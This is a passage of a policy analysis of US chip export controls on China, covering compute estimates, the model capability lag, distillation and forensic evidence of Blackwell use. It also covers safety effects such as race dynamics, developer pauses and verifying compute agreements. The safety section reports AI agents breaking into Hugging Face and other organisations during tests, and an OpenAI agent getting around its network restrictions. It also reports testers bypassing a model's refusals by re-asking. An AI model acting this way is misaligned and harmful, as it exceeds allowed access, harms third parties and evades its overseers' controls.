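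CUDA may also tie developers to Nvidia less than either side assumes. Chan reports that Huawei has made the Ascend 950PR more compatible with CUDA so that developers can switch more easily. If they can move their programs in weeks, years of Nvidia sales will have created little lasting dependence. If companies outside China start choosing Huawei while Nvidia chips are available at normal prices, that would be better evidence of Huawei's progress than sales in China, where Beijing can reserve the market for it.

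## Effects on the gap between American and Chinese AI

Chip controls limit how much computing power Chinese developers have, but many officials care more about how good Chinese models are. In October 2026, according to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress estimated that the United States had about 16 times as much training compute as China and that the best Chinese models were about 6.5 months behind. That lag is short given the difference in compute.

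### How much compute China has

The institute estimates that China has access to about 4.6 million H100-equivalents and will have 8.8 million in 2027. It counts Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. The amounts below are calculated from the institute's estimates of the rented and smuggled shares for 2026, as reported by Mint.

| Source of compute | 2026 | 2027 forecast |
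|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.1 million (24%) | 2.8 million (32%) |
| Smuggled | 1.0 million (22%) | Included in the next row |
| Chinese-made chips and legal imports | 2.5 million (54%) | 6.0 million, including smuggled chips |
| Total | 4.6 million | 8.8 million |

The institute expects American-designed chips to provide about 65% of the 2027 total, or 5.7 million H100-equivalents. If nearly all the rented chips are American, about 2.9 million of those would be in China. The forecast came before the November rule on remote access, so its figure for rented chips is now the most doubtful.

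Other estimates differ a good deal. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compared a count of the chips China had obtained, about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, with an estimate of how many it needed. It estimated that running Chinese chatbots, recommendation systems and other services would take about 431,000 H100-equivalents, and training new models another 128,000. ChinaTalk then assumed that only 20% of China's chips were in use at any time, which raised the total needed to 2.8 million.

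The close match is weak evidence because ChinaTalk considers any figure from 10% to 30% plausible. The total would be 5.6 million at 10%, 4.6 million at 12% (matching the institute's figure), and 1.9 million at 30%. ChinaTalk's own November figures imply about 6 million. China acquired many chips during 2026, but differences in method probably explain much of the spread.

All these totals measure theoretical speed, so they don't show differences in what the chips can do. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that covers AI risk, reports that Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI in 2026, all just below the export limits. These cards run models well but are much less suitable for training large ones.

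### What the 16-to-1 ratio compares

Estimates of the American advantage range from 5 to 1 to 50 to 1, largely because they compare different things.

| Ratio | What it compares | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 1 | AI computing power that each country produces | 80,000 Hours |
| 16 to 1 | Computing power for training | Institute for Progress, October 2026 |
| 7 to 1 | Chips located in each country | Epoch AI's shares of 72% and 10% |
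| 5 to 1 | AI supercomputers in 2025 | Institute for Progress |

The production ratio is the highest because China supplements the chips it makes by importing, smuggling and renting American ones. The location ratio leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

80,000 Hours describes the 16-to-1 figure as a ratio of all AI computing power, but that can't be right if China has 4.6 million H100-equivalents, because the United States would then need about 74 million. China had about 2 million at the end of 2025. If that was 10% of the world's total, the world had about 20 million. Adding everything Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026, and a generous allowance for other makers, brings the worldwide total to less than 60 million. ServerNews describes the figure as a ratio of training compute, which is much more plausible.

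### How researchers measure the lag

The 6.5-month figure means that the best Chinese models now do about as well on a broad set of tests as the best American models did 6.5 months earlier. No single test works for such comparisons over several years, because models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by putting models and tests on one scale. Their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the institute used. It assumes that a model's score on a test is roughly

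score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how quickly scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. By fitting these numbers to many results at once, researchers can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took tests in common with both.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. It scores models on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1 in November 2025, close to the 144.9 and 146.8 of two OpenAI models released seven months earlier.

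The uncertainty range for Kimi K2 Thinking runs from 142.8 to 147.0, which equals more than three months of progress at the usual rate. The institute's 6.5 months and Epoch AI's average of seven are therefore practically the same.

### Converting compute into time

A simple formula shows how long a lag to expect from a given compute ratio. If the compute used to train leading models grows by a factor g each year, a country with 1/R as much is behind by

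lag in years = ln(R) ÷ ln(g)

If compute grows fivefold a year, a 16-fold gap amounts to a lag of ln(16) ÷ ln(5), or about 1.7 years. Training methods also improve, and if they make each operation three times as productive every year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the lag falls to about one year.

The one-year figure assumes that Chinese developers get new methods as soon as American ones do. If methods reached them as late as compute does, the lag would be 1.7 years again. The result also depends on the ratio:

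| American advantage | Growth in compute only | Growth in compute and efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 | 21 months | 12 months |
| 7 to 1 | 15 months | 9 months |
| 5 to 1 | 12 months | 7 months |

The Institute for Progress got a similar answer from the capabilities index. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports that the institute expected a 16-fold advantage to produce a lead of about 13 months, twice the lag it observed.

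### Why the lag is shorter than expected

The institute attributes the difference to distillation, which it estimates closes about half the gap. 80,000 Hours compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This is the same finding in another form, because halving the lag in this formula means taking the square root of the ratio, which reduces it from 16 to 4.

Distillation has certainly grown. Anthropic says Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, over nine times the total it had earlier attributed to three other Chinese companies. CNAS (2026) adds that once one Chinese developer has absorbed the gains, others can then distill its model. But subtracting the observed gap of 6.5 months from the expected 13 also gives half the gap, and that method would attribute to distillation the effects of everything else that helps Chinese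 labs. Chan (2026) doubts that distillation explains all of their progress, since it can improve a model only so far and American researchers recognise many of the labs' published methods as real innovations.

Ideas also spread without distillation, sometimes quickly. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding model, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published limited information about it.

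Chinese developers have worked hard on efficiency because they are short of chips. DeepSeek developed a form of attention, the step in which a model relates each word to the others, that needs less computation, and Z.ai (Zhipu) adopted it. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking to run with four-bit numbers. American labs can copy such methods, so each one narrows the gap only for a while.

In Epoch AI's data, compute and scores are only loosely related. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 16 times as much compute for GPT-5 as Moonshot did for Kimi K2 Thinking, but GPT-5 leads by 5 points, or about four months. By a speculative estimate, xAI's Grok 4 used about 120 times as much compute as Kimi, and it leads by only 2.4 points. Distillation and better engineering probably both help explain why these leads are so small, but the scores can't be used to determine how much each contributed.

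The split between training and serving users seems a less likely explanation. ChatGPT has more than twice as many users each week as ByteDance's chatbot has each month, so American companies need many chips to answer questions. If they used a smaller share of their chips for training than Chinese companies do, the training ratio would be lower than the ratio of all chips. But the published ratio is higher for training, at 16 to 1, than for chips by location, at 7 to 1. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, also said in January 2026 that serving customers used most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research.

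Benchmarks may overstate the abilities of Chinese models. Developers can tune a model for well-known tests, and distilled data may help more with these tests than with unfamiliar work. According to Heffernan, a joint American and British assessment found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was well below the latest American models in cyber capabilities. Estimates of the lag are also based on release dates, so they leave out models that American companies have built but not released.

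Stanford's 2026 AI Index compared the leading American and Chinese models on Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. In March, the American model had 1,503 points and the Chinese one 1,464, which means that users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The Index put the gap at 2.7%, but that percentage means little because an Arena rating has no natural zero. This small gap may understate the difference in ability, because Arena measures which answers people like, and many of their questions are too easy to separate the best models.

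### What Chinese developers say about their limits

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it acknowledged that the larger version fell short of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

Warnings about the November rule are more specific. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin cites a person familiar with Moonshot who said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. A source told Reuters that the rule could delay Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.5, until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

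These warnings come from anonymous sources, and the rule cannot explain all of the GLM-5.5 delay. The model was due in November, but the rule took effect only on the 19th, and existing providers have until February to get licences. Zhipu may also have had less data from American models. Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. Chan told VOA that such disruption affects updates to existing models first, while reduced remote access mainly affects the large training runs behind new flagship models.

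### The chips behind six Chinese models

Developers rarely disclose what hardware they used, but on 12 November 2026 Will DePue's research group, Unemployment Labs, published evidence drawn from the models. The group attributed six models released since April by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies may not buy without a licence.

Before training, software fills a new model with random-looking numbers. A starting number called a seed determines the sequence, and the chip divides the work among its processing units. Kasanmascheff explains in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* that the number of units affects where each value goes. With 48 units, one fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but with 40, it fills positions 1, 41 and 81. Training changes most of these values but leaves a few almost untouched, such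 as those for symbols that never appear in the training text.

DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for any that would reproduce the surviving values. Two models matched the B200 or B300, which have 148 processing units, and four matched the GB200 or GB300, which have 152. When he then ran the software on real chips, a B300 exactly reproduced 445 of the 469 rows he had selected from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An H100 could not reproduce those rows, but it did reproduce the surviving values in DeepSeek's older V3. The method was also right for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* (2026).

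This is strong evidence about which chip created the starting values, but weaker evidence about which chips trained the model, because a developer could use different machines for the two steps, though it would have little reason to. An AMD chip with about half its units switched off can also produce the same layouts. DePue ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and thinks it very unlikely for the other five models. Exporting the AMD chip to China also requires a licence.

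Outside checks of DePue's results are limited so far. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed his results, but he doesn't name them. In mid-November, his public code lacked data for two of the six models, and no outside group had repeated all the tests on physical chips.

DePue also estimated that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each needed thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) notes that he has little confidence in these numbers. If they are roughly right, each cluster was about ten times the size at which the November rule now requires a licence.

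The weights do not show where the chips were. An American official told Reuters in February that DeepSeek's Blackwells were probably in Inner Mongolia, which would mean that someone had smuggled them (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official also expected DeepSeek to remove signs of American chips from the model, but if DePue is right, some signs remained.

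Some Chinese labs seem not to have had Blackwells. The latest models that DePue examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun matched the older Hopper generation. His findings still weaken the argument that the short lag proves chip controls don't matter, because some of China's best models apparently depended on chips that the controls were meant to block.

### How far the remote-access rule extends the American lead

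ChinaTalk has modelled how far the November rule extends the American lead in compute, measured by how long the rule delays Chinese companies in reaching a given amount. The model counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, including rented ones.

The result depends most on how much rented compute the rule stops, which accounts for about half the spread in ChinaTalk's results. Each 10 percentage points stopped adds a little over a month of delay, so the rule would have to stop a little over half of the rented compute to cause a six-month delay by the end of 2028. That could happen if the rule covers 95% of the rented compute, BIS licenses a quarter of that, and a quarter of the remainder leaks through intermediaries. If BIS instead licensed half of the covered compute and half of the remainder leaked, the rule would stop only 24% and the delay would be less than three months.

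A six-month delay in China's compute would add much less than six months to the American lead in models. The Institute for Progress expects China's compute to roughly double in a year. At that rate, a six-month delay would leave China with about 30% less compute than it would otherwise have, raising a 16-fold American advantage to about 23-fold. By the formula above, that adds about 1.5 months to the expected lag, or 2.6 months if efficiency gains are left out. ChinaTalk warns that its model reflects compute, not capability, and that distillation and stolen weights probably narrow the gap between models.

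The effect on one company could be much larger than the average. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily than others on overseas data centres. If Moonshot would otherwise have built China's best model, a delay there could widen the national gap by more than these averages suggest. But Chinese companies could replace some of the lost compute by smuggling more chips or renting them inside the United States, which the rule does not yet cover.

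### What would have happened without controls

No estimate shows how good Chinese models would be if the United States had never restricted chips. The October 2022 rule came several weeks before ChatGPT, and Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, so there is almost no period before the controls to use for comparison. American companies also had far more money to spend and might have had a large lead even without the controls.

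The available substitutes each answer a narrower question:

| Substitute | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Future supply | With no exports or smuggling, the US would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 (Institute for Progress) | Depends on whether one counts four-bit or eight-bit speed |
| Size of the permitted sales | The 50% cap might allow about 890,000 chips, equal to about 19% of China's 2026 total | Assumes that Beijing lets companies take delivery |
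| Investment | The largest US cloud companies planned to spend about $764 billion in 2026, and their Chinese counterparts $102 billion | The controls themselves reduce what Chinese companies can buy |
| A country without controls | France's Mistral scored 134.9 in May 2025, below the 139.3 that DeepSeek had reached in January | One company, with far less money than its American rivals |

The estimate of 890,000 chips comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, and the spending figures are Goldman Sachs projections that Heffernan cites.

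The investment figures probably give the best rough guide to the controls' effect. If Chinese companies could have bought the same chips at the same prices, American companies would still have added about 7.5 times as much compute because they spent more. By the formula, that ratio implies a lag of about nine months, compared with twelve at a ratio of 16 to 1, so the controls would account for about three months. The true effect could be larger, because Chinese companies might have invested much more if they could have bought the best chips. It could also be smaller, because distillation offsets part of any gap in compute.

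Better evidence may come in 2027, when researchers can compare models released after the February deadline by Chinese labs that depend heavily on rented chips and by labs that do not. If Moonshot falls behind labs that train mostly inside China, the rule is a likely cause, unless American companies have blocked Moonshot's distillation more effectively than its rivals'.

### One good model or many copies

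The 6.5-month lag is between the two countries' best models and does not measure how much work each country can do with its models. A company has to distill or train a model only once, but it needs chips for every copy it runs. If both countries had the same model and used the same share of their chips to run it, a 7-to-1 American advantage in chips would let the United States run seven times as many copies.

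The difference in scale is still growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which helps Google produce its AI chips, shipped enough of them in the third quarter of 2026 to equal 2 million H100s. That is more than 40% of the Institute for Progress's total for China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

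The number of chips matters a great deal for research, because a lab with more of them can test more ideas at once. If AI systems do more of the research, the lab can also run more of those systems. Businesses need enough chips to serve all their customers at a reasonable speed. But Chinese developers can reach foreign customers without supplying the chips, because they publish their models' weights.

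How much compute a military needs for AI depends on the task. An H100 running a model with 100 billion weights at 20% of the chip's peak speed could generate about 2,000 tokens a second, enough for 40 copies of the model generating 50 tokens a second each. A unit with 1,000 H100s could in theory run 40,000 copies. Planning an operation or looking for flaws in one piece of software might need far fewer copies. Controls that leave China with millions of chips can't prevent such uses, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy concludes that nobody can feasibly control who uses H200s in China or for what. For these tasks, the quality of the best available model matters more than how many chips the country has. A compute shortage would matter more for watching millions of video feeds or attacking thousands of networks at once.

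## Effects on safety

Supporters of chip controls say the controls could make AI safer in three ways: by delaying adversaries' access to dangerous AI abilities, by giving the leading developers time to be careful, and by making it possible to keep count of AI chips, so that governments could check whether others were complying with an agreement. Evidence for one claim does little to support the others. For example, a delay of a few months could help people defend their computer networks even if no American company ever slowed down.

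### Delaying dangerous abilities

A hostile government with fewer chips should take longer to develop models that can help with serious attacks, and criminals who rely on models published by that country's developers should get such models later. This delay improves safety only if the attackers can't get an equally good model elsewhere and defenders use the extra time. Hacking is a good test case because researchers can measure models' hacking ability on simulated networks, and anyone can download several of the best Chinese models.

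In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The study found that two leading Chinese open-weight models did about as well as American closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

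AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, such as attacking a website or working out how a program functions, with five attempts at each. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

In a harder test, the models tried to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading model for hacking even when it came out, so V4-Pro lagged the leading models by more than seven months on this test. The network had no active defenders, so these results are weak evidence of how well the models could attack a well-protected bank. AISI also thinks it slightly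 underestimated the open-weight models, because it didn't adapt its methods to get their best performance.

During the lag, companies with access to the best closed models can use them to find and repair flaws in their own software. Suppose a software maker takes two months to find and fix a flaw, and its customers take three more to install the update. Those five months fit within a seven-month lag but not a four-month one. Once people have downloaded an open model, nobody can recall it to allow more time for repairs. V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. At the developers' listed prices, a full attempt on the simulated network cost $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.5.

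AISI measured the lag but not its cause, and the lag shrank while the chip controls were in force. If DePue's analysis of model weights is right, V4-Pro's developer used Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips, while Zhipu used the older Hopper generation. The model that was better at hacking may therefore have come from the company with the older chips. The previous section's investment comparison suggested that controls account for about three months of the general lag between Chinese and American models. If the same were true of hacking, defenders would have had one to four months without the controls instead of four to seven. That would be a substantial benefit, but the estimate is very rough.

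The later British and American test, which used 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, found Moonshot's Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models. Kimi K3 still beat GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. AISI had seen two American models make unusually large gains in April, and it warned in July that its earlier results did not predict whether open-weight models would match those gains. A wide margin in scores doesn't directly show how many months behind a model is. Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from helping with attacks.

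Controls on China also do nothing about dangerous American models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, as OpenAI later acknowledged. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*), which is wrong as a general statement.

### How much a lead helps in a race

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that withholding chips from autocracies gives democracies a buffer they can use to build AI more carefully. This works only if the leading developer knows it is ahead of its closest rival and chooses caution over a bigger lead.

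*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses this choice with a simple model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

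A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by reducing its own safety to just below s − Δ. On average, winning this way is worth s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The second team will hold back as long as the second amount is at least as large, so the safest level at which the leader still wins is

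s = Δ ÷ e

up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.2 gives 40% safety and a lead of 0.4 gives 80%. A lead of 0.5 gives complete safety, and a larger one adds nothing.

The lead has this effect only because the teams know about it. If each team knows only its own capability, more capable teams take more care, whatever their actual lead. If no team knows even its own capability, all teams choose the same level of safety. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ = 2.

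| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More information raises the risk in this example because a team that knows it has a close rival, or that it is weak, takes fewer precautions. Keeping all the teams ignorant is never more dangerous than letting them know about themselves or each other. But if precautions slow a team down a lot relative to differences in capability, and enmity is low, the race can be safer when every team knows about all the others than when each knows only about itself.

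These percentages are not forecasts, and the model leaves out a lot. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that developers need some safety for their systems to work in the real world. This is true of everyday reliability, which customers notice, but less true of precautions against rare disasters, which a company can skip for years without losing a sale.

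In the model, only the lead over the closest rival matters, and an American developer's closest rival is usually another American company, which chip controls do not slow down. If OpenAI is two months ahead of Anthropic and six ahead of DeepSeek, extending its lead over DeepSeek to eight months doesn't make it safer for OpenAI to pause. The national lead helps American companies be cautious only if they slow down together, by agreement or because the government makes them.

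### Have American developers used their lead to be careful?

American companies stopped some work in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around its network restrictions during training. OpenAI then said it would pause training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to software tools, the Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters.

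A two-week pause would use up about 7% of a 6.5-month lead, so the companies could pause with little risk of a Chinese developer overtaking them. But each pause followed an incident or a failure in the company's own tests. A company might have stopped for those reasons even if it had been behind, so the pauses don't show that a lead over China made anyone more careful.

Anthropic's written policy is better evidence that a lead can matter. Semafor reported that in February 2026 the company dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the choice in the race model, though the competitor could be American.

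Some AI company leaders have called for a joint slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to using such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Coordinating the pace would do more than evaluators to help the country use its lead, but neither company could do it alone. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that humanity could lose control of AI and urged researchers to leave the "default path", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development.

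The Trump administration, which controls the export rules, mostly wants to extend the American lead. "We must stay ahead," Bessent said in November. Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins", using "SI", short for "super intelligence", as his preferred term for AI. Frudd also reports that Trump wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" but would reject any that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. So far the federal government has not required American companies to use any of their lead for safety work.

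### What an agreement based on compute would check

If governments agreed to limit AI development, each would want proof that the others were complying. Inspectors could look for large clusters of chips, which are fairly hard to hide. They would need a reasonably complete count of the chips, access to the sites that hold them, and a way to tell permitted work from forbidden work.

A count of AI chips would start with factory records, which would show how many exist. Owners would declare where their chips were, and inspectors would visit and compare the totals. Location checks on the chips could reduce the number of visits. Inspectors could check what the chips were doing by using stored fingerprints of model weights, which Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, partly for international agreements.

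*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a much stricter system. The institute is a non-profit that expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic. Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, and owners would have to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents at a monitored site. The cluster limit would make the training limit harder to evade, because 16 hidden H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need about two and a half years to reach 10²⁴ operations. The proposal would stop most work on leading models. Training DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, took more than three times the permitted number of operations.

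A limit that low leaves little room for mistakes in counting chips. Nobody has publicly located about 50,000 of the Nvidia chips that Megaspeed imported. If they were all H100s in one cluster, they could reach 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours. A limit of 10²⁷ operations would be easier to check, because the same chips would need about ten months to reach it, which would give inspectors time to find them. But it would also allow much more powerful models, and better training methods would make it less effective each year.

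Export controls make it easier to count AI chips in some ways and harder in others. They have led to customer checks, sales records and tracking software that inspectors could use. But they have also created the smuggling trade, and the owners of smuggled chips have good reason not to declare them. If Chinese companies had bought those chips openly, Nvidia would know how many it had sold to each. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for smuggled chips, or many would stay hidden.

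### What the US–China dialogue has produced

Neither China nor the United States appears to have proposed counting chips. Their first official dialogue on AI under the current arrangement took place in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States. China's Commerce Ministry said the dialogue was part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same officials can therefore discuss safety alongside chips and minerals, which makes a combined deal possible but also means that trade disputes could disrupt the safety talks.

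Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The incident channel wouldn't limit what either country builds, but it could be useful if, for example, an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, because Beijing might otherwise think the attack was deliberate.

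Bessent wanted the next round to go further and expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the two countries should discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such talks could lead to common standards without either country revealing how many chips it owns.

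Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington released its rule on rented computing power. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But according to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Compliance would be very hard to check, because an outsider can't see whether an officer considered a computer's recommendation or just approved it.

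The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. Neither government appears to have published an account of it by early December. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December. By then the dialogue had produced a channel for reporting incidents and general promises, but no limit on AI development and no inspections.

### Do the controls make the world less safe?

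Critics argue that chip controls make the race more dangerous by making China more hostile. In the race model, if controls increase the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raise enmity from 0.4 to 0.75, safety falls from 50% to 40%. Chinese officials present the controls as an obstacle to good relations. Sky News Arabia reported that China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of double standards for criticising Chinese regulations while restricting exports itself, and called on it to end such unilateral measures. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that the United States needed to address the "negative factors" it had introduced.

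However, the new rule did not stop the Shenzhen meeting or the promises of cooperation made there. Xi's team has its own reasons to want limits on military AI and a way to report accidents. In mid-November the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called for governments to cooperate on AI, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026). El Balad reported that Huang Jing, a professor at Shanghai International Studies University, described managing the risks of military AI as urgent. He was welcoming a joint statement in which China and the Netherlands supported international rules on military AI and continued talks about export controls. Chinese officials and researchers don't treat the controls as a reason to refuse all safety talks. But talks require little of China, and hostility would matter more if it had to admit inspectors.

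The controls also encourage China to make chips that foreigners can't monitor. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, which appear in the records of companies subject to US rules. Huawei's chips increasingly come from SMIC, a Chinese company, and American inspectors already need Beijing's permission to visit Chinese sites. If China could make all its own chips, verifying an AI agreement would depend much more on its cooperation.

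Supporters reply that China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls, which is fair, and that Huawei's expected output in 2026 is only about 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. That small share is reassuring about competition but not about verification, because Huawei's chips from 2026, running together at 40% of peak speed, could in theory do 10²⁶ operations in less than two days. A stronger reply is that an agreement could put inspectors in Chinese factories too. Few Chinese factories can make advanced processors or high-bandwidth memory, so those few would be fairly easy to monitor if Beijing allowed it.

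Export controls also weaken Washington's bargaining position. Washington could have offered China secure access to good chips in return for inspections or limits on AI training. That offer becomes less valuable as China's own chips improve, and less credible each time Washington changes its rules. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China has little reason to make concessions if it expects more controls whatever it does.

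Supporters can answer that Washington has something to offer only because it restricts chips. This is convincing as long as the government can and will relax the controls. But the bills in Congress would make some controls much harder to lift. So far, Washington has traded chip access for minerals and revenue, and it has not publicly offered China more chips in return for safety commitments.

The last major objection is that controls concentrate power. Five American companies already own most of the world's AI computing power, and the November 2026 rule makes it easier for American companies than for local ones to build in Southeast Asia. Governments without their own chips depend on Washington's permission or on a few cloud companies. If advanced AI is as powerful as its developers expect, this concentration would give a few executives and officials enormous influence.

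Defenders of the controls can point out that the chip industry was highly concentrated before 2022 and that a few large developers are easier to regulate than hundreds of small ones. The race model gives this view some support, because two teams cause fewer disasters than five in every column of the table. But the model counts any AI that works as its makers intended as a success, and leaves out what the winner does with it, which is the critics' main worry. Export controls aimed at China do not protect against an American company or government that abuses its position. Preventing such abuse would require separate laws.
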